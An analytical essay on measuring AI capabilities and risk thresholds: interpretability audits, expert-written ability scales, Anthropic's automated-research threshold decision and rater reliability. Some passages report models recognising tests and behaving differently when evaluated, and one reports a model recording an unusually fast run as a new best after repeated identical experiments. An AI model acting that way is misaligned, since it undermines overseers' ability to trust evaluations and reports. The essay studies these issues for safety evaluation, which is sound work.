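The contrast method starts with a trait that someone has named, so it uses an expert category from the start. Yang and colleagues sorted their prompts under eight hazards, including cyber abuse and privacy abuse, which they had taken from existing benchmarks before looking inside any model. Lu and colleagues discovered their main dimension statistically, but only among roles on a list they had written with an AI model's help. Similarly, Forbes's study of symptoms could find only dimensions that the DSM's criteria covered.

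Researchers who use sparse autoencoders still have to choose which features matter, but they make that choice later. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features with a test for misbehaviour they already knew about. They also tried ranking the features using only the training data, without the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But the researchers don't know whether they could have identified which of those features mattered without a test for the behaviour.

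Someone also has to sort through the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Averaging the activations over each turn of the conversation before looking for features makes the list much shorter but loses some detail. An AI judge could pick out the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with averaged ones.

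Starting from an expert's category does no harm if researchers can discover that it is wrong, and studying model internals sometimes lets them do so. Wang and colleagues began with a single misalignment score and found that different features produced different kinds of misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features could cause factual errors. This suggests that "misalignment" is too broad a category, much as a single cyber score can hide separate skills.

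### Comparing one model with another

A regulator needs a scale that means the same thing for every model. Test scores can provide one because every model can take the same test. Activations can't be compared directly, since the hundredth activation in Qwen has no particular relation to the hundredth in Llama. Lu and colleagues therefore compared where the roles fell on each model's three main dimensions. A correlation near 1 means the roles fell in nearly the same arrangement in both models.

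| Dimension | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Near zero |

The largest dimension appears in all three models, which supports the idea of a common assistant axis. The third-largest dimensions have little in common across models. Qwen's seems to run from empathetic to blunt roles, and Gemma's from solitary to sociable ones. Even on the shared dimension, each model has its own units, so a cut-off of 5 for Qwen has no obvious equivalent for Gemma.

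Directions transfer better between a model and its descendants. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Each probe took its direction from a base model and worked about as well on two successors, a reasoning model and a chat model, even though the direction had rotated by as much as 35 degrees. Two directions 35 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they are still similar. But a cut-off for flagging requests that was set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

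Outsiders can't read the activations of a model that its developer keeps private, so Lu and colleagues had to use open-weight models, none of them at the frontier.

### How developers use internals before release

Anthropic has used model internals mainly to check whether it can trust its alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that when Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations to suppress that recognition as part of their audit.

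For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant sparse-autoencoder features. In the audit before release, they also used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 had treated a conversation as a test without saying so. Because the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

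These audits used internals to interpret behaviour, but none turned an internal reading into a threshold. Anthropic's researchers are also cautious about the tools. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

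Lindsey argues, in part, that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes internal monitoring more urgent. Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

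## The case for expert-written scales and mixed schemes

Experts can also write dimensions in advance instead of deriving them from test scores or model internals. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for risk aversion. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a set of expert-written scales for capabilities.

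### Grading the items before the models

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which make any item harder. A nineteenth measure covers how hard the answer is to guess. Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes what an item demands at every level from 0 to "5 or above", with three examples per level. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

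Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade every item with the rubrics. They then ran 15 language models on the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate that level, they kept only the items on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level.

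In an example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the items selected for natural-science knowledge correctly and had a measured ability of 4.3. Copying the hardest of these items 500 times would lower the model's average score to below 40%, but it would not change the model's success rate at each level or its measured ability.

The profiles can explain results that look odd on a leaderboard. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61.8% on an easy set of olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also demands much more scientific knowledge, which may explain why the model didn't score higher on it. The grades can also reveal misleading labels. One civil-service exam benchmark is labelled a test of logical reasoning, but by Zhou and colleagues' criteria it measures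 knowledge of the applied and social sciences.

### Predicting success on new items

The simplest way to predict whether a model will succeed on an item is to compare the model's abilities with the item's demands. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning, and an item demands 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The S-shaped formula σ(ability − demand) gives 0.92 and 0.96, and their geometric mean, 0.94, is the predicted chance of success. For an item that demands 5 and 4, the formula gives 0.38 and 0.57, and the prediction is 0.47.

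Zhou and colleagues tested formulas of this kind with all the scales, but a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, did better. It learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure. They compared the random forest with two methods that use only an item's text. One fine-tunes a language model to predict success, and the other represents the words as lists of numbers.

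The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that the method assigns a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures for the text-based methods on new benchmarks come from the preprint.

| Items to predict | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
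| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales have no advantage on familiar tasks and a modest one on new material. On new benchmarks, their probabilities differed from the real success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

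The scales' advantage over the fine-tuned model almost disappears for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models and the one that matters most here. On new benchmarks, the scales scored 0.71 in predicting o1's results, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.70. The researchers think the battery has too few very hard items to show where such models fail.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the percentage of correct predictions.

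### Scales that don't depend on the models tested

The ADeLe Team sees the method's independence from any particular group of models as its main advantage over factor analysis. In a note urging other researchers to adopt ADeLe, the team points out that factor analysis finds no factor for an ability that nearly every model has or nearly every model lacks, because the scores hardly vary. The team also objects that the scale of Epoch AI's index can shift whenever someone adds models or benchmarks.

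The case for expert-written scales is strong in dangerous-capability evaluation, where the most worrying ability may be one no model has yet shown. Factor analysis can't find such an ability, but an expert can describe what level 5 of it would look like. The scales can also separate abilities that rise together in current models. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other, regardless of how the two correlate.

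New models can still outgrow the scales. ADeLe has very few good items at level 5 or above, so an ability score of 6 is extrapolated from the fitted curve. To fit the curves, the researchers also assumed every model would fail at level 20 and gave that assumption half the total weight. In the preprint, they propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10 and above, for the hardest items. Evaluators would have to keep writing new levels as models improved, though the old levels would keep their meaning.

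### The judgements inside the scales

People also have to choose the scales. Zhou and colleagues adapted theirs from an earlier list of 14 abilities that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and they acknowledge that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden". Their results give some reason to doubt that 18 is the right number of scales. With only five of the scales and the guessability measure, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar tasks and hardly changed on new benchmarks. With only guessability, unusualness and length, it was still 0.74 on familiar tasks, so a good part of the predictive power has little to do with any named ability.

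The most useful scales also differ between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most important predictor for the Llama models but was not among the top ten for the DeepSeek family. The value of knowing an item's demand for logic therefore depends on the models tested, even though the demand itself may not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators should keep all the scales, because a selection that suits today's models may not suit later ones.

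The ADeLe team goes further and suggests that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, provided evaluators check which scales predict results. The paper's own tests are hard to reconcile with that. Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning levels from education, scored only 0.66 on familiar tasks, lower than the 0.73 from asking GPT-4o how hard each question was. Checking predictions can show that a set of scales is poor, but someone still has to write a better set.

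Grading items on the scales also requires judgement. GPT-4o's grades agreed well with the consensus of five people, and replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 barely changed the predictions. But as the preprint acknowledges, there is no correct answer for how much reasoning an item demands. People and models could agree on a level and both misjudge what makes the item hard for an AI.

### Combining categories with scales

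In a mixed scheme, experts decide which harm a developer must prevent and when it must act, and a model's score on a dimension is evidence of whether the model has reached that point. Psychiatry has also tried mixed schemes for personality disorder.

Expert-written scales suit a mixed scheme because they describe tasks and models in the same units. Suppose experts judge that the hardest step of an attack requires level 4 planning. A model with a planning ability of 4 would complete that step about half the time, and an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A cautious developer would therefore set the threshold well below 4. A threshold on an extracted factor can't be linked to the attack in this way until someone works out what a given score allows a person to do.

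The example is invented, and ADeLe doesn't show whether its scales would work this well for real hazards. An ADeLe co-author argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the method could make AI models safer. But none of the 20 benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, and the researchers left out robotics and tasks involving images. They invite others to add scales designed for safety.

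### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has already used a dimension within a risk category, though the dimension was extracted rather than written by experts. It describes the process in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The category was automated research, and the danger was a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

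Under the version of Anthropic's scaling policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wanted the threshold to take effect early in the loop, before progress became extreme.

The acceleration counts only if AI caused it, since a laboratory can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers. Anthropic therefore had to find out whether progress had accelerated and, if so, why.

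Anthropic's existing tests could no longer rule out that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. In one test, the model has to speed up the training of a language model. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up. The company kept reporting the results to compare models but did not use them in its decision.

### A bend in the capability index

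Anthropic used its own version of Epoch AI's index. This version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The company plotted its best models' scores against time, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

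The choice of breakpoint can change the result. In an invented example, a company's best score rises from 100 to 118 over 18 months, reaches 122 three months later, and jumps to 132 after another three months. For simplicity, each line runs from the first score of its period to the last. With a breakpoint at month 18, the score rises by 1 point a month before it and 2.3 after it, a ratio of 2.3. With a breakpoint at month 21, the rates are 1.05 and 3.3, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio is higher because the later breakpoint gives the final jump more influence.

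Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Progress had apparently sped up, but the range was too wide to show whether its pace had doubled. Even a precise ratio of 2 would not have met the threshold by itself, because the index measures benchmark performance, not the cause of the gain.

Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Few were difficult enough to match Mythos Preview's ability, so its score had a wide margin of error, and another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably with the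 data and method.

### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the reason it can least support in public, because the advances are commercially or scientifically sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers some further details.

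Anthropic also pointed out that the index measures past effects. The slope leading up to Mythos Preview reflects any help earlier models gave in building it, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview could contribute to later models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also limits how reassuring the index can be. By the same argument, a straight line would have shown only that earlier models had not sped up progress, yet Anthropic treats a lack of acceleration as good evidence that AI is not doing so.

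The next reason came from a survey in which technical staff reported being about four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview as without AI. Testing new ideas at scale also takes computing power, so Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress. Doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on that power, which is hard to measure, and on how well staff can judge their own productivity.

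Finally, when Anthropic looked into early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it followed up only the positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

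The four reasons make it plausible that human research caused most of the bend, but they are harder for outsiders to check than the index because they depend mainly on interviews, staff surveys and internal estimates.

### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The main reason was that, to employees who used it every day, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic accepts that the basis for the judgement is difficult to show to outsiders.

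To make the judgement clearer, Anthropic published some of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview had to make a program run faster. After it finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast result as a new best. In another, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its facts.

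Other evidence was less reassuring. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. However, the problem was unusually easy to check, and the model did not finish the task, partly because it ran out of time.

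### METR's objections to the staff survey

Anthropic had relied on its employees' views before. In its February 2026 risk report, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker model to be very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

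The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was a probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR also objected to the framing, because the survey's title referred to a safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out and one heading described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

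Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But following up only the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk. METR's own trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

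METR also argued that a model could create the danger without replacing every researcher. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, examples of its mistakes, and results from the index. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still thought outside evidence was necessary. It published the review in May without redactions, though Anthropic could have vetoed it.

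The survey for Mythos Preview was not much larger, with 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. The numbers for the previous model had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question with participants. Anthropic suspected the same would happen this time but did not hold those discussions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not.

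### What the index added

The index was useful as a warning because it showed an acceleration that the saturated research tasks could not have shown. Anthropic then had to look for the cause and publish an explanation that others could question. The acceleration is also a likely reason for the company's lower confidence.

The ratio probably did not change the verdict, which depended on what caused the acceleration and whether the model could do a researcher's job. An index of benchmark scores measures neither. Anthropic would still have needed to ask what Mythos Preview could do for its successors if the ratio had been 1, and could still have attributed the acceleration to human researchers if it had been 6.

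A mixed scheme would constrain the developer's decision more if the developer said in advance how the dimension would affect that decision. For example, Anthropic could fix the breakpoint and the set of benchmarks before testing a model, and name a ratio that would trigger an outside investigation of the cause. METR suggests adding measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

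Expert-written scales could bring the measurement closer to the threshold. In the survey on Mythos Preview, employees named weaknesses such as managing ambiguous work over a week, checking results and understanding the organisation's priorities. Experts could write levels for each of these skills and ask senior researchers which levels their own jobs demand. The hard part would be finding test items because, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview already does very well on the tasks that are defined well enough to serve as formal tests.

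## Do evaluators and repeated measurements agree?

Experts decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and analysts decide which tests belong on one dimension. A second panel of experts, or a second set of models, might lead to a different answer.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters can seem to agree well because one verdict is rare. Suppose each flags 10 of 100 model answers as dangerous, and they both flag the same 5. They also agree that 85 answers are harmless, so their raw agreement is 90%. But if each had flagged 10 answers at random, both would flag a given answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would still agree on 82% of answers on average.

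Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had flagged 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The lower figure reflects the fact that when one rater flags an answer, the other flags it only half the time.

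In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took the same psychiatric interview twice. For social anxiety disorder, the two results matched for 80% of people, but kappa was only 0.29. Of the 16 people who received the diagnosis at least once, four received it both times.

If most models fall well short of a dangerous-capability threshold, evaluators could agree about nearly all of them and still disagree about the few that come close to it or cross it. An agreement statistic corrected for chance can help reveal this, but many researchers don't report one. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no such statistic, though its author chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems.

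### The DSM-5 field trials

Before DSM-5 appeared, researchers tested its proposed diagnoses at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians, assigned at random and unaware of any earlier diagnosis, interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. They interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computerised symptom checklist. The researchers did not exclude patients who had several disorders. This was a harder test than the DSM-IV trials, in which highly trained clinicians assessed carefully selected patients, and two clinicians often rated the same videotape.

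*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and 8 in children. They run from −0.03 for self-injury without suicidal intent to 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. Some diagnoses also varied greatly from one centre to another:

| Diagnosis in adults | Lowest centre | Highest centre | All centres together |
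|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Major depression | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The figure for depression may be low partly because some patients have several problems. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression and an anxiety disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree about PTSD but disagree about the other two diagnoses. Similarly, two AI evaluators could agree that a model carried out a network intrusion but disagree about whether it was also evidence of loss of control.

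Before the results of the DSM-5 trials were out, psychiatrists disputed what level of agreement would be acceptable. The trials' designers argued that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, because diagnoses in other areas of medicine are often no more reliable, and that one above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". Researchers who had run the DSM-III trials replied that their own overall kappa had been 0.66, and that psychiatrists had long considered anything below 0.4 poor. The DSM-5 team answered that clinicians in the older trials had chosen which patients to assess, which tends to inflate agreement, and that most of the samples had been tiny.

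Nine of the 23 diagnoses fell below 0.4. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, called them mixed. It estimated that about two-thirds of patients in a general practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit.

Researchers also give the same kappa value different verbal labels. A value of 0.44 is "good" on the scale used for the DSM-5 trials, "moderate" in *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders*, a study of preschool children, and "fair" according to other researchers. A standard tied to the decision would be more useful. For scores that determine whether a developer can release a model, *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. None of the 23 diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials reached 0.80 on kappa.

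### What a cut-off costs

For graded ratings, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between raters or random error.

Patients in the DSM-5 trials also rated their own symptoms on graded scales before each interview. Their depression ratings had intraclass correlations above 0.6, compared with a kappa of 0.28 for the diagnosis of depression. But each patient completed both of their own questionnaires, whereas two different clinicians made each diagnosis. A graded scale does not necessarily make a difficult judgement consistent. When clinicians used one to rate their concern about suicide, reliability was mediocre for adults and indistinguishable from chance for children.

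*Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) describes a fairer comparison, with the same raters each time. The parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, and again one to two weeks later. The two sets of totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Converting each rating to a yes or no lowered it to 0.74. When the researchers used those yes-or-no answers to decide whether each child met the criteria for depression, kappa was 0.44, and only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria the first time still met them the second time. Lahey and colleagues caution that the two statistics are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a drop.

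If two measurements of the same trait correlate at 0.80 and both follow a bell curve, their yes-or-no verdicts have a kappa of about 0.59 when everyone above the middle counts as positive, and about 0.51 when only the top tenth do. A yes-or-no verdict discards the distance from the cut-off, so a tiny change across the cut-off counts as much as a move from one end of the scale to the other.

How often a small change in score alters a yes-or-no verdict depends on how many results lie near the threshold. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, so a slightly worse run could have changed the verdict. Anthropic had also recently updated its test of virology questions with images. Mythos 5 beat Opus 5, another Anthropic model, by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version but lost to it by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one. The ranking reversed, but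 the verdict did not change because all four scores were far above that test's threshold of 0.22.

### Experts who rate AI models

Anthropic's decision on CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, depended partly on experts who used the model to plan an attack and rated how much it helped. On their scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. If the first two both gave it a 3, the average is 2, a score that none of the three chose.

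Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the gap could reflect different scenarios or different skill in questioning the model, as well as different standards. Having all three experts rate the same transcripts would help separate these explanations.

None of the experts gave the model a 4, so they agreed on the point that mattered most for CB-2. Kappa can't show whether that agreement is impressive, because if every rater always answers no, chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Anthropic could test whether the raters would recognise a 4 by mixing in advice from a world-leading specialist without telling them.

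*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, reaches the same verdict as Anthropic but relies on the evidence the company had published. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that a new panel would give similar ratings. The review criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although the company had given outside testers a version of the model to examine for other risks.

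Experts can disagree widely even when they rate identical material. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlations for a single rater still ranged only from 0.087 to 0.295, with 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Across all the ratings it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between the answers.

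These figures make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was. A typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three. When most answers are of similar quality, even small disagreements produce a low intraclass correlation. Rare verdicts have a similar effect on kappa. Disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest for those about attention-deficit disorder.

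Averaging these three raters raises the overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525, and eleven raters of the same kind would bring it to about 0.80. Averaging helps when raters disagree at random, but much of this disagreement came from different standards. For example, the psychiatrists rated whether the chatbot was clear about its own limits. One gave high marks only if it explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. When this psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave it a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither standard.

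Psychiatrists have also found such differences between professional communities. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a study from about fifty years ago, which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. A company that recruits all its experts from one community could miss such a difference, no matter how many it recruits.

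Raters can also agree on a score but disagree on the reasons for it. To check their AI judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations from their alignment test. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the people's average scores. When the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the AI and the people agreed on 70% of the conversations. People disagreed most about the borderline conversations.

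The raters also marked which desired and undesired behaviours they had seen. The AI judge's choices matched those of most human raters fairly well for desired behaviours (F1 of 0.69) but hardly at all for undesired ones (F1 of 0.11). Petrova and Burden suggest that vague criteria or the survey's design may be partly responsible. If the result holds up, an AI judge could be good enough to rank models but not to sort failures by type, for example to tell a developer whether a low score reflects deception or poor handling of a correction.

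### Dimensions that change with the models

Analysts who extract a dimension from test scores need to check whether other models would give similar numbers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for the sharpness of test items (called discrimination, the *a* in the item formula). They randomly split their models in half ten times, fitted the formula to each half separately, and checked how sharp the 25 sharpest items from the first half were in the second. On average, those items kept only 28% of their sharpness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

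An item's maximum information is proportional to the square of its sharpness, so an item that keeps 28% of its sharpness provides only about 8% of the information the analyst expected. This loss matters for short tests built from the items that look sharpest.

Some decline is inevitable, because the items that look best in one sample do so partly by chance. Small samples make the problem much worse. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. Such a perfect split is far more likely among a hundred models than among several thousand people.

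Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore used regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values unless the data strongly support them. The items then kept 68% of their sharpness on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but part of the stability comes from the analysts' assumption about which values are plausible.

The sample is also thinner than the count of 192 models suggests, because many of them are related, belonging to families such as Llama, Qwen and GPT. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the effect:

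effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is how strongly results correlate within a family. If the 192 models came from 16 families of 12, with an r of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 30 unrelated models. The family sizes and the correlation are invented, but the real loss of information could easily be large.

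Random splits probably hide some of this weakness, since they tend to put models from the same family in both halves. A better test for a regulator would leave out whole families and check whether the items still discriminate well among models from a developer excluded from the fitting.

One form of parallel analysis supported three factors in these data and another supported two, so even the number of dimensions was unsettled. Extracted dimensions are also affected by unreliable judges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to leave 35 models out of the factor analysis because an automatic judge had failed to score at least one answer from each.

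### Why agreement is not enough

Graded scores are more reliable than yes-or-no verdicts, at least when many cases lie near the cut-off. Evaluators can keep the graded score and apply a threshold afterwards, so readers can see how narrowly a model passed. Graded scores have this advantage whether experts write the scale or analysts extract the dimension from data. Neither approach is clearly more reliable on the available evidence, because experts can apply different standards and fitted values can change with the sample of models.

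Even excellent agreement would not show that a category is a good one. The symptoms of PTSD, depression and generalized anxiety disorder did not form clusters in Forbes's data. Yet PTSD was among the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials, while the other two had some of the lowest kappas. For these three diagnoses, clinicians' agreement therefore did not indicate whether the symptoms clustered.

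Automatic scoring can produce perfect agreement and still be wrong, because a fixed scoring rule makes the same errors every time. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an evaluation in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

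## Do the categories and dimensions measure something real?

Two evaluators could always agree on how to apply a risk category or score a dimension, even if neither corresponds to anything in the models. Psychiatrists worried about the same problem with their diagnoses even before DSM-III made them more consistent, and they have proposed several ways to check whether a diagnosis is more than an agreed label.

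### What makes a diagnosis valid

*Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) proposed gathering evidence for a diagnosis in five ways: describing the illness, running laboratory tests, excluding patients with other disorders, following patients over time and studying their relatives. When Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia, the follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. They concluded that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not mild schizophrenia.

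DSM committees now weigh 11 kinds of evidence, called validators, which can conflict. For example, a diagnosis might predict how patients respond to treatment but share most of its genetic risk with another disorder. Psychiatrists have no standard method for weighing one validator against another, as Aftab explains in *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*.

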